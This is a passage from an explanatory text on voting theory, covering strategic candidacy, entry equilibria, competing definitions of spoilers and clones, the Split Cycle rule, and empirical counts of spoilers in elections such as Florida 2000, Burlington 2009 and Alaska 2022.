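A procedure can also elect candidates by chance. Under a *random dictatorship*, each voter has a fixed probability of being drawn, and the voter drawn chooses the winner. For example, one of the 100 ballots in Profile 1 could be drawn at random. If c withdraws, the only effect is that c's 25% chance of winning passes to b. Since c prefers to win, c has no reason to withdraw. In general, candidates who withdraw from a random dictatorship can only give away their own chances of winning.

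In *Candidate stability and probabilistic voting procedures*, Rodríguez-Álvarez (2006) proved that, when candidates do not vote, random dictatorships are the only unanimous probabilistic procedures that never give a candidate a reason to withdraw, whatever the set of potential candidates. If only particular sets have to be stable, more flexible lotteries are possible. Random dictatorship has no permanent dictator and can treat all voters equally, so it is more attractive than any deterministic procedure that meets the conditions. Its drawback is that a candidate with very little support may win. If 99 of 100 voters rank a first, the other ranks a last, and each voter is equally likely to be chosen, a loses one time in a hundred.

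### Choosing any number of candidates

The conflict also disappears if the group can elect any number of candidates, as when a society admits new members. *Candidate Stable Voting Rules for Separable Orderings* (Hatsumi, 2009) assumes that preferences are *separable*, which means roughly that whether someone wants a candidate in the group does not depend on who else gets in. A rule is then candidate stable if and only if it decides on each candidate independently of the others. For example, a society could admit everyone whom at least half of its members want. An unsuccessful applicant who withdraws does not affect who else gets in, because the applicants are not competing for a limited number of places.

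## What happens when candidates choose whether to run

Unless a unanimous voting procedure has a dictator, some candidate will sometimes gain by leaving the full field. The impossibility theorem does not determine who runs in the end, because one withdrawal may give another candidate a reason to leave or to come back. A slate is an *entry equilibrium* if no candidate on it would get a better result by leaving and no absent candidate would get a better result by joining, as long as everyone else stays put. Candidate stability requires the full slate to be an entry equilibrium in every profile. As before, the candidates have no vote, each ranks themselves first, and they care only about who wins. They would also all strongly dislike an election in which nobody ran.

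In Profile 1 under plurality, c decides the result if a and b are both running. If c prefers b to a, c stays out and b wins. If c prefers a to b, c runs and a wins. The voters' rankings are the same in both cases, so the winner depends on the preference of a candidate who has no vote and would come last.

There are other equilibria. Candidate b running alone is one, whatever c prefers, because b beats any single rival who joins. The same is true of any Condorcet winner under a rule that decides two-candidate contests by majority. Candidates a and c running together is also an equilibrium, which a wins. Candidate b would neither gain nor lose by joining while c is running.

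Equilibrium may also not determine which candidate should withdraw. In *Strategic Candidacy Games with Lazy Candidates*, Obraztsova, Elkind and colleagues retell a story by the economist Nicolaus Tideman, who at 12 ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If each girl and her supporters preferred the other girl to Tideman, either girl could have withdrawn and her friend would have won.

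### The French regional elections of 2015

In December 2015 the French Socialist Party was in much the same position as c. The far-right National Front had won the most votes in the first round of the regional elections on 6 December. According to LSE's *French regional elections* (2015), its leader Marine Le Pen had a commanding lead in Nord-Pas-de-Calais-Picardie in the north, as did her niece Marion Maréchal-Le Pen in Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur in the south. The Socialists, who had come third in both regions, withdrew their lists before the second round and asked their supporters to vote for the conservatives. In that round, a week after the first, the conservative Xavier Bertrand beat Le Pen with 57% of the vote and his fellow conservative Christian Estrosi beat her niece with 54%, according to The Connexion's *FN wins no regions but increases vote*.

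Writers on strategic candidacy often use this case and get a detail wrong. Sabato, Obraztsova and colleagues (2017) write in *Real Candidacy Games* that the Socialists' withdrawal ensured the success of a centrist, but Bertrand and Estrosi both belonged to Les Républicains, the main conservative party. The Socialists were helping their usual opponents, and the example fits the model well because a losing candidate needs only to prefer one of the remaining rivals to the other.

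It is harder to say whether the withdrawals decided the result. Mediapart's *French local elections* attributes the National Front's failure to win any of the 13 regions largely to tactical voting and the two withdrawals. But in the eastern region now called Grand Est, the third-placed Socialist candidate defied the party and stayed in, and the National Front lost there too. The model also leaves out what the Socialists lost by withdrawing, since a party without a list in the second round won no seats on the regional council.

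French parties used the tactic again in the 2024 legislative elections. Lang and colleagues credit the withdrawals with preventing the election of more than 100 far-right candidates.

### Successive elimination

Committees often vote by successive elimination, in which the winner of each vote meets the next candidate in a fixed order. In *Voting by successive elimination and strategic candidacy*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2002) asked who can win when the voters think ahead and the candidates choose whether to run. They assumed that majority votes never tie.

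Their *candidate stable set* contains everyone who wins in some entry equilibrium, for some order of voting and some preferences among the candidates. The majority result between each pair of candidates is held fixed. Two older sets bound it:

- The *top cycle* is the smallest group of candidates whose members all beat everyone outside the group.
- The *uncovered set* contains every candidate whom no rival covers. One candidate *covers* another by beating both that candidate and everyone that candidate beats.

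The candidate stable set contains the uncovered set and lies inside the top cycle, and it can differ from both. For any rival, an uncovered candidate beats either that rival or someone who does. A member of the candidate stable set may need a chain of up to three wins leading to a rival, and a member of the top cycle may need a longer one. If everyone had to run, only uncovered candidates could win, so strategic entry slightly enlarges the set of possible winners. *Strategic Voting and Strategic Candidacy* proves that working out who belongs to this larger set is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

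Dutta and colleagues give an example in which the enlargement harms the voters.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | c>d>a>b |
| 2 | d>a>b>c |
| 3 | b>c>d>a |

Every voter prefers d to a, yet a can win. Suppose the order of voting is c, a, b, d, and candidates b and d both prefer a to c. If a, b and c run, the first vote is between c and a, and the winner faces b. Voters can see that b would beat c but lose to a, so the first vote is in effect a choice between b and a, which a wins by 2 to 1.

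If d joined, the last vote would be against d, who would beat a or b but lose to c. The earlier votes would then in effect be choices between c and d, and c would win. Since d prefers a to c, d stays out. b stays in because c would beat a if b left, and c cannot gain by leaving because a would still beat b. The slate of a, b and c is therefore an entry equilibrium. It does not violate the Pareto condition, which applies only to candidates who are running.

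### Elections with no equilibrium

When voters think ahead, successive elimination always has an entry equilibrium, whatever the order of voting and the candidates' preferences. With only three potential candidates, every voting procedure has one. With four, Dutta and colleagues found that there is sometimes no equilibrium under a procedure in which individual voters take turns narrowing the choice.

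Plurality can also fail with four candidates. In an example from Lang and colleagues, three voters rank d>c>a>b, two rank b>a>c>d and two rank c>b>d>a. The other six voters each have a different ranking: d>b>c>a, d>a>b>c, a>b>c>d, a>c>b>d, a>d>b>c and b>c>d>a. Ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. The candidates' own rankings are a>b>c>d for a, b>a>c>d for b, c>d>a>b for c and d>a>b>c for d.

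| Running | Votes, in the same order | Winner | Who gains by moving | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 3, 3, 2, 5 | d | b leaves | a |
| a, b, c | 4, 4, 5 | c | a leaves | b |
| a, b, d | 3, 5, 5 | b | d leaves | a |
| a, c, d | 5, 3, 5 | a | c leaves | d |
| b, c, d | 4, 3, 6 | d | b leaves | c |
| a, b | 7, 6 | a | c joins | c |
| a, c | 6, 7 | c | d joins | a |
| a, d | 5, 8 | d | b joins | b |
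| b, c | 7, 6 | b | d joins | d |
| b, d | 7, 6 | b | c joins | d |
| c, d | 7, 6 | c | a joins | a |

Whichever candidates are running, at least one candidate gains by entering or withdrawing. This is true even when only one candidate is running, because there is no Condorcet winner and so some rival can always enter and win.

Lang and colleagues used a computer to find elections with no equilibrium, where some candidate wants to enter or withdraw whatever the slate. Saari had proved that, with suitable ballots, plurality can produce any pattern of winners across the slates, so Lang and colleagues only had to search for a pattern with no equilibrium. The Borda count allows fewer patterns because the same head-to-head tallies determine its winner on every slate. This is why it always has an equilibrium with four candidates, though not with five.

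### Common rules compared

The table gives the largest number of potential candidates for which Lang and colleagues' results guarantee an equilibrium. For the last column, the equilibrium must also elect whoever would win if everybody ran. The results assume an odd number of voters and a fixed order for breaking ties.

| Rule | Some equilibrium | One that keeps the full-field winner |
|---|---|---|
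| Plurality | 3 | 2 |
| Veto (fewest last places) | 3 | 2 |
| Runoff between the top two | 3 | 3 |
| Instant runoff | 3 | 3 |
| Borda count | 4 | 3 |
| Maximin (least bad head-to-head result) | 4 | 3 |
| Uncovered set | 4 | 3 |
| Top cycle | 6 | 3 |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | Any number | Any number |

With three candidates, the last column depends on whether a rule can elect a *Condorcet loser*, a candidate who loses to every rival head to head. Suppose w wins when all three run. If w beats at least one rival head to head, then those two running is an equilibrium, because w would still win if the third candidate entered. But if w is a Condorcet loser, a rival who prefers the other rival to w will withdraw from the full field so that the other rival wins. Plurality can elect a Condorcet loser. In the lunch example, milk won although majorities preferred both beer and wine to it.

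Copeland's rule, which is Llull's old method, has an equilibrium in which the candidates are the full-field winner w and everyone w beats. No rival can change the result by leaving, because w beats all of them. An outsider who beats w can't change it by joining either. Adding the remaining candidates would give w no more wins and could only add to the others' wins. So anyone who finished ahead of w after the outsider joined, whether on wins or on the tie-break, would also finish ahead of w in the full field, which is impossible because w wins there.

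Candidates may not end up at this equilibrium. Lang and colleagues give an example in which c loses to all three rivals, while a beats b, b beats d and d beats a. When all four run, a, b and d have two wins each, and a wins on the alphabetical tie-break. If b prefers d to a, b gains by withdrawing, because d then beats both remaining rivals. After that, no candidate gains by entering or withdrawing, so d wins. It is also an equilibrium for only a, b and c to run, in which case a wins, but candidates who start with all four running and enter or withdraw one at a time will not reach it.

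Groups of candidates can destabilize more elections than individual candidates can. Lang and colleagues prove that under almost any common voting rule, with three or more candidates, there are elections in which some group can always gain by changing which of its members run, whichever candidates are currently running. Profile 3 is such an election if each candidate has the same ranking as the voter who puts them first. For example, a beats b when only those two run, but if b leaves and c joins, c wins, which both b and c prefer.

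### Candidates who like or dislike running

The basic model treats candidates as indifferent to running when it makes no difference to the winner. Obraztsova and colleagues study "lazy" candidates, who prefer not to run in that case. Under plurality, every equilibrium with lazy candidates is also an equilibrium of the basic model, but the basic model can have others. Two-candidate slates are never stable with lazy candidates, since the loser would withdraw. In Profile 3, with alphabetical tie-breaking and the candidates' preferences just described, there is no equilibrium with lazy candidates.

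In *Strategic Candidacy with Keen Candidates*, Lang, Markakis and colleagues (2019) assume the opposite, that candidates prefer to run if doing so makes no difference to the result, perhaps for the publicity. They cite research by Damien Bol and others, who found that more candidates run in plurality and runoff elections than the basic model predicts.

In Profile 1, if candidates are lazy, the only equilibrium is b running alone, whatever c thinks of a and b. If they are keen, a and b both run, and c joins them only if c prefers a to b. A small change in the candidates' motives can therefore change who wins.

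Even under Copeland's rule, there may be no equilibrium when candidates are keen to run. Lang, Markakis and their co-authors simulated elections with five candidates and 101 voters, drawing every ranking at random. Under plurality, when candidates had no liking for running, about a quarter of the elections had 16 equilibria, the maximum possible. This happens, for instance, when one candidate wins whenever they run, so nobody else's decision affects the result. When candidates liked running even slightly, most elections had a single equilibrium, usually with everybody in the race, but about 10% had none. Real voters' rankings are not random, so these shares are a poor guide to actual elections.

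### When voters are strategic too

*Strategic Voting and Strategic Candidacy* assumes that voters and candidates have single-peaked preferences, and finds that whether plurality and similar rules elect the Condorcet winner depends on who can coordinate.

Suppose five candidates stand on a line in the order a, b, c, d, e. Eleven voters like a best, and three like each of the others best. Candidate b is the Condorcet winner, but a wins under plurality with 11 votes. No other candidate can change that alone, because one withdrawal gives a neighbour at most three more votes. No single voter can change it either. But if c, d and e all withdraw, b beats a by 12 to 11, and all three prefer b to a because preferences are single-peaked. In general, if voters are honest and no group of candidates can gain by jointly changing whether they run, the Condorcet winner wins.

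Coordination among voters can also lead the Condorcet winner to run and win. If another candidate were winning, the majority who prefer the Condorcet winner to that candidate could all put the Condorcet winner first. The Condorcet winner would then win whenever they ran, and so would always run.

Even if candidates coordinate, the Condorcet winner can lose when voters are strategic but act alone. Suppose three voters have a, b and c as their respective favourites, and all three vote for c whenever c runs. Candidate b, in the middle, is the Condorcet winner. No voter gains by switching to b, because c would still win by 2 to 1. Coordination among the candidates does not help either, because only c's withdrawal would change the result and c does not want to withdraw.

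## When a losing candidate counts as a spoiler

A strategic candidate withdraws after seeing that running would lead to a worse result. Voters and journalists use the word "spoiler" for a candidate who stays in the race, loses, and changes who wins.

The standard example is Florida in the US presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488, so Bush won by 537 votes. If Nader had not run and all his supporters had voted for Bush or Gore, Gore would have needed 49,013 of them, just over half. The ballots recorded only first choices, so nobody can check how Nader's supporters would have voted without him, but Holliday and Pacuit think it reasonable to assume that Gore would have won.

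In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, voters ranked the candidates. The Progressive Bob Kiss won by instant runoff, although majorities preferred the Democrat Andy Montroll to Kiss and to the Republican Kurt Wright. Holliday and Pacuit use a simplified version of this election in which r is the Republican, d the Democrat and p the Progressive.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 37 | r>d>p |
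| 29 | d>p>r |
| 34 | p>d>r |

Instant runoff eliminates d, and p then beats r by 63 to 37. Without r, d would beat p by 66 to 34, so r is a spoiler. Burlington later repealed instant runoff.

### Any loser whose removal changes the winner

Under the simplest definition, b is a spoiler for a if a would win without b, but neither wins when b runs. If b wins, a has simply lost to a stronger rival. A rule that never produces such a spoiler passes the removal test, which *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure 2026) calls *independence of losers*. Strong candidate stability is the same requirement restricted to withdrawals from the full slate.

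Nader and the Burlington Republican both fit this definition. A candidate in a nine-voter election also fits it, though it is much less clear that anything went wrong there.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a>c>b |
| 4 | c>b>a |
| 2 | b>a>c |

Here a beats c by 5 to 4, b beats a by 6 to 3, and c beats b by 7 to 2. Every candidate loses to another, but c loses by only one vote. Two more voters who ranked c first would make c the Condorcet winner, while a would need four more and b six. The *Minimax* rule elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, which is c. Holliday and Pacuit (2023) show in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* that any rule that satisfies a short list of axioms must choose a Minimax winner when there are three candidates.

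Without b, however, a beats c by 5 to 4. If c wins the three-way election, b counts as a spoiler for a, and the result violates strong candidate stability. Electing a or b would violate it too, because every possible winner of a three-candidate cycle has such a spoiler. Strong candidate stability therefore doesn't distinguish among the three results, although c has the best claim to win.

It asks too much because it ignores the majority of 6 to 3 for b over a.

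Holliday and Pacuit also consider a Wikipedia definition, which adds the condition that most voters who prefer b to c also prefer a to c. This condition does not exclude the case either, since both voters who prefer b to c also prefer a to c. Supporters of a could still say, correctly, that a lost because b ran. Holliday and Pacuit leave open whether the everyday word "spoiler" covers the case, and ask instead which effects a voting rule ought to prevent.

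### Clones

The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a narrower answer in 1987, which concerns only clones, the candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another. *Independence of clones* has two parts:

- Removing a clone does not change which of the other candidates outside the group win.
- A clone wins before the removal if and only if one of the remaining clones wins after it.

Suppose Florida had collected rankings, and Bush's voters ranked Gore second, Gore's ranked Nader second and Nader's ranked Gore second. Gore and Nader would then be clones. Plurality elects Bush when both run but elects Gore, by 3,009,741 votes to 2,912,790, when Nader does not, so it violates the condition. In practice, some voters would surely have ranked Bush between Gore and Nader, so the two would not have been exact clones.

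Tideman's condition does not cover r's withdrawal in the simplified Burlington election, because r is not a clone of any other candidate. The clones are d and p, and if either withdraws, the other beats r by 63 to 37, as the condition requires. Instant runoff satisfies independence of clones in every election but still elects p here. In Profile 1, c is also not a clone of b, because 35 voters rank b>a>c.

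Exact clones are also rare in large elections. Delemazure found none in 1,070 Scottish local elections, even though parties often ran several candidates. The analysis counted only voters who ranked every candidate. In the average election, 24% of those voters ranked at least one other candidate between the two who came closest to being clones.

A voting rule that prevents exact clones from being spoilers can fail to do so when a few voters rank another candidate between them. The following ballots come from Delemazure's proof that this happens under instant runoff, with numbers chosen to give 101 voters.

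| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 24 | a>b>c>d |
| 24 | b>a>c>d |
| 24 | d>a>b>c |
| 25 | c>d>a>b |
| 2 | a>d>b>c |
| 2 | b>d>a>c |

All but four voters rank a and b next to each other. Instant runoff eliminates d, who has 24 first places, then c, and a wins. If b withdraws, a has 50 first places, d has 26 and c has 25. Instant runoff then eliminates c, whose votes go to d, and d beats a by 51 to 50. If a withdraws instead, d beats b by the same score. In larger electorates with the same pattern, the share of voters who rank another candidate between a and b can be arbitrarily small.

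It would be unreasonable to require near-clones to behave exactly like clones. Suppose k voters rank a>b>c, k rank c>b>a and one ranks a>c>b. Then b and c are clones, and a and b would be too without the last voter. Candidate a beats both rivals by one vote and seems the right winner. If a withdraws, the strict condition requires its near-clone b to win, but b loses to c by one vote. Delemazure uses these ballots to show that every rule that decides two-way contests by majority fails the condition, however close to clones the candidates must be for it to apply. The 101-voter example is more troubling because the winner changes when a losing candidate withdraws.

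### Immunity to spoilers

Holliday and Pacuit's own definition depends on how the voters compare the two candidates concerned. Candidate b spoils the election for a, in a way that a rule should prevent, if three things hold:

- a would win if b did not run
- more voters prefer a to b than prefer b to a
- neither a nor b wins when both run.

A rule satisfies *immunity to spoilers* if no candidate ever spoils an election under it. In Burlington, r spoils the election for d, since 63 voters prefer d to r. Nader spoils the Florida election for Gore, since more voters surely preferred Gore to Nader than the reverse. In the nine-voter example, b does not spoil the election for a, because 6 of the 9 voters prefer b to a.

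Suppose there are three candidates, majority rule settles two-way contests, no majority vote ties, and the rule names one winner. The rule is then immune to spoilers if and only if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. If a Condorcet winner d lost to w, the third candidate would be a spoiler, because d would beat w if that candidate withdrew, and a majority prefers d to that candidate. In a majority cycle, the rule can elect any of the three without creating a spoiler. The only loser whose withdrawal would change the result is the one the winner beats, and that loser is not a spoiler because a majority prefers them to the new winner.

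Like Tideman's condition, immunity to spoilers applies to every slate, which matters when several candidates split a vote. In a March 2016 poll of Republican voters, Donald Trump led with 30% of first choices, although 57% preferred Ted Cruz to him, 57% John Kasich and 56% Marco Rubio. Trump might still have led if any one rival had withdrawn. Similarly, in the earlier plurality example with 45 voters for a and 55 for b, c or d, b wins only if both c and d withdraw. There is no spoiler in that example under a definition limited to one withdrawal from the full field. With just a, b and c running, however, c keeps b from beating a by 55 to 45, which violates immunity to spoilers.

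Political parties may care about a different harm. Pierczyński and Szufa imagine an election in which Party A runs two candidates, Alice and Adam, and Party B runs only Bob.

| Percentage of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 46 | Adam>Alice>Bob |
| 5 | Alice>Bob>Adam |
| 43 | Bob>Alice>Adam |
| 6 | Bob>Adam>Alice |

Plurality and instant runoff both elect Bob. Without Adam, Alice would beat Bob by 51 to 49, so Party A's supporters have reason to call Adam a spoiler. But he is not one under Holliday and Pacuit's definition, because 52% of voters prefer him to Alice. Alice and Adam are not clones either, because 5% of voters rank Bob between them. A primary would not help the party, since Adam would win it and then lose to Bob by 54 to 46.

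Pierczyński and Szufa propose rules that take the list of alliances as well as the ballots, and require that a candidate's withdrawal never make one of that candidate's allies win. This keeps a party from losing because one of its own members ran. It is less clear whether voters have been wronged, since the three candidates form a cycle in which Bob has the narrowest defeat, by 2 points.

In *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023), Hyman, Otis and colleagues reject the idea that a rule should always prevent what happened in Burlington. Two of them work for FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting. Their example is Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives. The Democrat Mary Peltola had 75,799 first choices, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had 58,973 and 53,810. Instant runoff eliminated Begich, and Peltola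 beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But head to head, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618, so Palin was a spoiler by Holliday and Pacuit's definition.

Hyman and colleagues reply that a candidate with 31% of first choices is far from irrelevant. They say instant runoff compares two candidates using only the ballots of voters who do not prefer another major candidate, defined as one who finishes above the lower of the two. Without the ballots of Palin's first-choice voters, Peltola leads Begich by 75,799 to 53,810. They compare this to a party primary, where outsiders cannot vote, and appeal to freedom of association.

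The comparison with a primary is weak here because this election chose a representative for all Alaskans, not a party's nominee. Of the voters who ranked Palin first, 34,049 put Begich second and 3,652 put Peltola second, so these voters had expressed a preference between those two. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their argument needs information about the electorate that the ballots do not contain.

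### Stability for winners and Split Cycle

Immunity to spoilers permits a result that seems at least as bad as the ones it forbids. Suppose three voters rank a>b>c, three rank b>c>a and three rank c>a>b. Then a fourth candidate, d, joins. Four of the nine voters rank d first and the other five rank d last. Each of a, b and c beats d by 5 to 4, but each also loses to one of the other two by 6 to 3. Minimax elects d, whose worst defeat is the smallest. Before d joined, a, b and c tied for the win, but now all three lose to a candidate whom a majority ranks last. This does not violate immunity to spoilers, because d wins and so does not count as a spoiler.

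Holliday and Pacuit therefore regard a stronger condition as more basic. *Stability for winners* requires that if a would win without b, and a majority prefers a to b, then a still wins when b runs, whether or not b also wins. The condition implies immunity to spoilers. It also extends the idea behind electing a Condorcet winner by protecting a winner from any newcomer whom that winner beats head-to-head.

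Both conditions allow a rule to name several winners, so it can be unclear whether a losing newcomer who breaks a tie is a spoiler. Suppose a and c tie head to head, and both beat a newcomer, b, but c beats b by more. It may be reasonable to break the tie in c's favour for this reason, although a then stops being a winner. *Near immunity to spoilers* allows this, because it protects a only if a would be the sole winner without b.

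Split Cycle satisfies stability for winners. It finds the weakest win or wins in every majority cycle before discarding any of them, then counts the remaining wins as defeats. The winners are the candidates whom nobody defeats. In the nine-voter example with margins of 1, 3 and 5, Split Cycle discards a's win over c, so b defeats a, c defeats b, and c wins. The simplified Burlington election has no cycle, so d defeats both rivals and wins.

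Split Cycle always leaves at least one candidate undefeated. If every candidate were defeated, one could move from any candidate to someone who defeats them, then to someone who defeats that candidate, and so on, until a candidate came up twice. The defeats would then contain a cycle, which is impossible because Split Cycle discards the weakest win in every cycle.

To prove stability, suppose a is undefeated without b and beats b head to head. Any other candidate's win over a must have been the weakest in some cycle. Adding b leaves that cycle and its margins unchanged, so the win still does not count as a defeat. Since b does not beat a, a remains undefeated.

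Other rules that elect Condorcet winners can fail. *Ranked Pairs*, which Tideman devised, takes the head-to-head wins in order from the largest margin down and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The candidate on top of the resulting ranking wins. Consider five candidates whose head-to-head wins, from largest to smallest, are as follows:

> c over e, e over b, a over b, b over c, c over d, d over a, e over d, a over e, d over b, c over a

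Some set of ballots produces such a list, because any margins are possible if they are all odd or all even. Without e, Ranked Pairs accepts a over b, b over c and c over d, and rejects the rest, so a wins. With e, it first accepts c over e and e over b. It must then reject b over c, so c wins. Adding e changes the winner from a to c, even though e loses and a beats e.

Split Cycle also discards b's win over c when e runs, so c is undefeated. But it still discards both wins over a, so a and c are joint winners and the group needs a tie-break. Holliday and Pacuit accept this drawback, arguing that Ranked Pairs picks a single winner here only by excluding a candidate who should have kept a chance of winning.

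The table, based on their comparison, shows which rules satisfy the three conditions. Of these rules, only the top cycle also passes the removal test for every loser, because each of its winners beats all the losers and removing a loser does not change the contests among the winners.

| Rule | Independence of clones | Immunity to spoilers | Stability for winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | No |
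| Borda count, recounted | No | No | No |
| Instant runoff | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked Pairs, with suitable tie-breaking | Yes | No | No |
| Minimax | No | Yes | No |
| Copeland | No | Yes | No |
| Top cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top cycle does so well partly because it selects many winners. In simulations with ten candidates and a very large electorate, it selected 4.68 winners on average, compared with 1.16 for Split Cycle.

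### Two poor tests for spoilers

A rule can violate Arrow's independence even when no candidate enters or leaves and the winner stays the same, although writers on voting, including Maskin, often justify the condition as a way to prevent spoilers. Plurality violated it in Profile 1 by swapping only the two losing candidates. Split Cycle also violates it, because changes in voters' opinions of a third candidate can create a cycle that cancels a defeat.

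Arrow's condition also cannot separate good rules from bad ones, because nearly every usable rule fails it. Plurality and Split Cycle both fail, but Nader's candidacy makes Gore lose only under plurality. One contrived pair of profiles is enough for a failure, so we cannot infer from a failure how serious the effect is or how often it occurs.

Passing the removal test proves just as little, because a rule can pass by ranking the candidates once and never recounting. Suppose Florida had ranked the candidates once by first-choice votes, with Bush ahead of Gore and Gore ahead of Nader. Striking Nader from the list leaves Bush on top, so this rule passes the test in the election that people cite as the standard case of a spoiler. The "rank once" Borda count passes in the same way, although c's place on the ballots still decides who wins in Profile 2. A removal test can detect spoilers only if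 officials count the ballots again without the candidate.

### Does the Borda count have spoilers?

Maskin claims that the modified independence condition, which the Borda count satisfies, is strong enough to rule out spoilers. This claim depends on how he defines a spoiler.

Maskin says that in ordinary speech, A spoils the election for B if B wins when A stays out but C wins when A runs, because A takes votes that would have gone to B. Arrow's framework has a fixed list of candidates, so Maskin treats an absent candidate as one whom every voter ranks last. A is then a spoiler for B if B beats C when everyone ranks A last, but C beats B once A runs and some voters move A from last place to first, changing nothing else.

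Profile 1 has the same numbers as Maskin's own example, with Trump as a, Kasich as b and Rubio as c. If all voters rank c last, plurality elects b by 60 to 40. If 25 voters then move c to the top, a wins. The modified condition rules this out. On those 25 ballots, c is below both a and b before the move and above both after it. The number of candidates between a and b therefore stays the same on every ballot, so their collective order must stay the same too.

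The first half of Maskin's reading causes no problem for the Borda count, because ranking c last on every ballot has the same effect on the other candidates as deleting c. The second half leaves out the possibility that voters place the newcomer in the middle of a ranked ballot.

In Profile 2, 45 voters rank a>c>b and 55 rank b>a>c. Deleting c changes the Borda winner from a to b, and voters prefer b to c by 55 to 45, so c has spoiled the election for b by Holliday and Pacuit's definition. Maskin's definition does not count c as a spoiler, because no voter ranks c first. Holliday and Pacuit object to Maskin's definition for this reason, using a five-voter election with the same pattern.

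Maskin sees no spoiler in these ballots. Candidate c takes no first places from b, and its position between a and b suggests that the 45 voters care strongly about the difference. But every voter in Profile 2 ranks c directly below a, so the two are clones. Under the Borda count, a party whose candidate would lose by 55 to 45 can therefore win by nominating a second candidate whom everybody likes slightly less than the first. Running similar candidates hurts a party under plurality but can help it under the Borda count, and a definition based on lost first places does not cover the second effect.

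The modified condition is therefore not enough to prevent spoilers in Holliday and Pacuit's sense. It is not necessary either, because Split Cycle prevents such spoilers but violates the condition. In Profile 3, a and b tie, but a defeats b if voter 3 changes their ranking to a>b>c, which keeps a directly above b.

### Coherent IIA

Holliday and Pacuit derive their protection against spoilers from *Coherent IIA*, their weaker form of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under this condition, if x defeats y, x must still defeat y after any change that keeps every voter's order of x and y and otherwise only removes other candidates or reduces the margins in other contests.

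Coherent IIA alone prevents complete reversals, in which x defeats y in one election and y defeats x in another even though each voter ranks the two the same way in both. Removing all the other candidates would preserve both defeats but make the two elections identical, and x and y cannot defeat each other in the same election.

Coherent IIA has a stronger consequence if the rule also meets three familiar conditions. It must treat voters alike, treat candidates alike and, in two-candidate elections, never remove a defeat because the winner gained support. A candidate can then defeat another in a two-candidate election only with a majority. Coherent IIA preserves a defeat when all the other candidates leave, so x can defeat y in a larger election only if x has a majority over y. The recounted Borda count violates this requirement in Profile 2, where a defeats b even though b has a majority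 over a, 55 votes to 45.

Stability for winners then follows. Suppose a is undefeated without b and a majority prefers a to b, but some candidate c defeats a once b joins. Then c is not b, since b has no majority over a. Coherent IIA implies that c still defeats a when b is removed, which contradicts the assumption that a is undefeated without b. The same argument works if a and b tie head to head.

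Many rules satisfy Coherent IIA, including one under which nobody ever defeats anybody. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) shows that Split Cycle is the only rule for choosing winners that satisfies Coherent IIA, five standard axioms, and two further conditions. The first is *Coherent Defeat*, under which a majority win outside every cycle counts as a defeat. The second is a form of *positive involvement*, the principle that an extra voter who ranks a winner first should not make that candidate lose.

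A losing candidate can still change the winner under Coherent IIA, which preserves defeats when cycles weaken but allows new ones. In the nine-voter election with margins of 1, 3 and 5, a's one-vote win over c does not count as a defeat while b is running. Removing b breaks the cycle, so a then defeats c.

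## How often losing candidates change the result

Under almost every usable voting rule, a losing candidate can change who wins some elections, so knowing which rules allow this does not help a city choose between them. It would be more useful to know how often it happens under each rule with ballots like those the city's residents cast, and how much the result changes when it does.

Under the rules that cities commonly use, deleting losers from recorded ballots (a removal test) reveals failures of independence in a few real elections out of a hundred. Changing the ballots (a ballot test) reveals failures in most simulated elections and, for some rules, in all of them.

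### Elections with one winner

*Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) examines ranked ballots from 444 elections held by governments and large organizations to find losers whose removal would change the winner. There were 29 such spoilers under plurality, or only about one for every 15 elections. There were 8 under the Borda count, 5 under instant runoff, and none under Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

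In a 2023 paper in *Public Choice*, David McCune and Jennifer Wilson compared plurality with instant runoff using 170 municipal and statewide elections in the United States. Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2026) write in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* that these results largely support the popular claim that instant runoff is almost free of spoilers. McCune and Wilson also asked how often the spoiler was a weak candidate, meaning one who loses to every rival head to head.

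*Ranked-choice voting and the spoiler effect* (Miller 2023) supplements its study with a complete analysis of three-candidate elections. If majority rule settles two-way contests and there are no ties, such an election has a spoiler exactly when the winner is not a Condorcet winner.

In a three-candidate instant runoff, the winner has already beaten the other finalist, so only the eliminated candidate can beat the winner head to head. Any spoiler must therefore be the other finalist, who had more first-place votes than the eliminated candidate. Unless there is a majority cycle, this spoiler loses head to head to both rivals. Sarah Palin was a spoiler of this kind in Alaska in 2022. She was weak by McCune and Wilson's standard, although she had more first-place votes than Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*,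 note that such cases are rare in American ranked-choice elections.

Majority cycles are rarer still. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but 2 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists could have had a spoiler in at most two of these elections. Cycles are more common in some other settings. Only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had a Condorcet winner.

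### Elections with several seats

Most Scottish council wards elect three or four members by *single transferable vote* (STV), which extends instant runoff to several seats. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and any surplus passes to the next choices on that candidate's ballots, with each ballot counting at a reduced value. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out.

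Brubach and colleagues define a spoiler as a losing candidate whose deletion from every ballot changes the set of winners. They tested 13 ways of counting the ballots from 999 Scottish elections, which had 3,473 seats and 4,006 losing candidates. The table shows some of their results.

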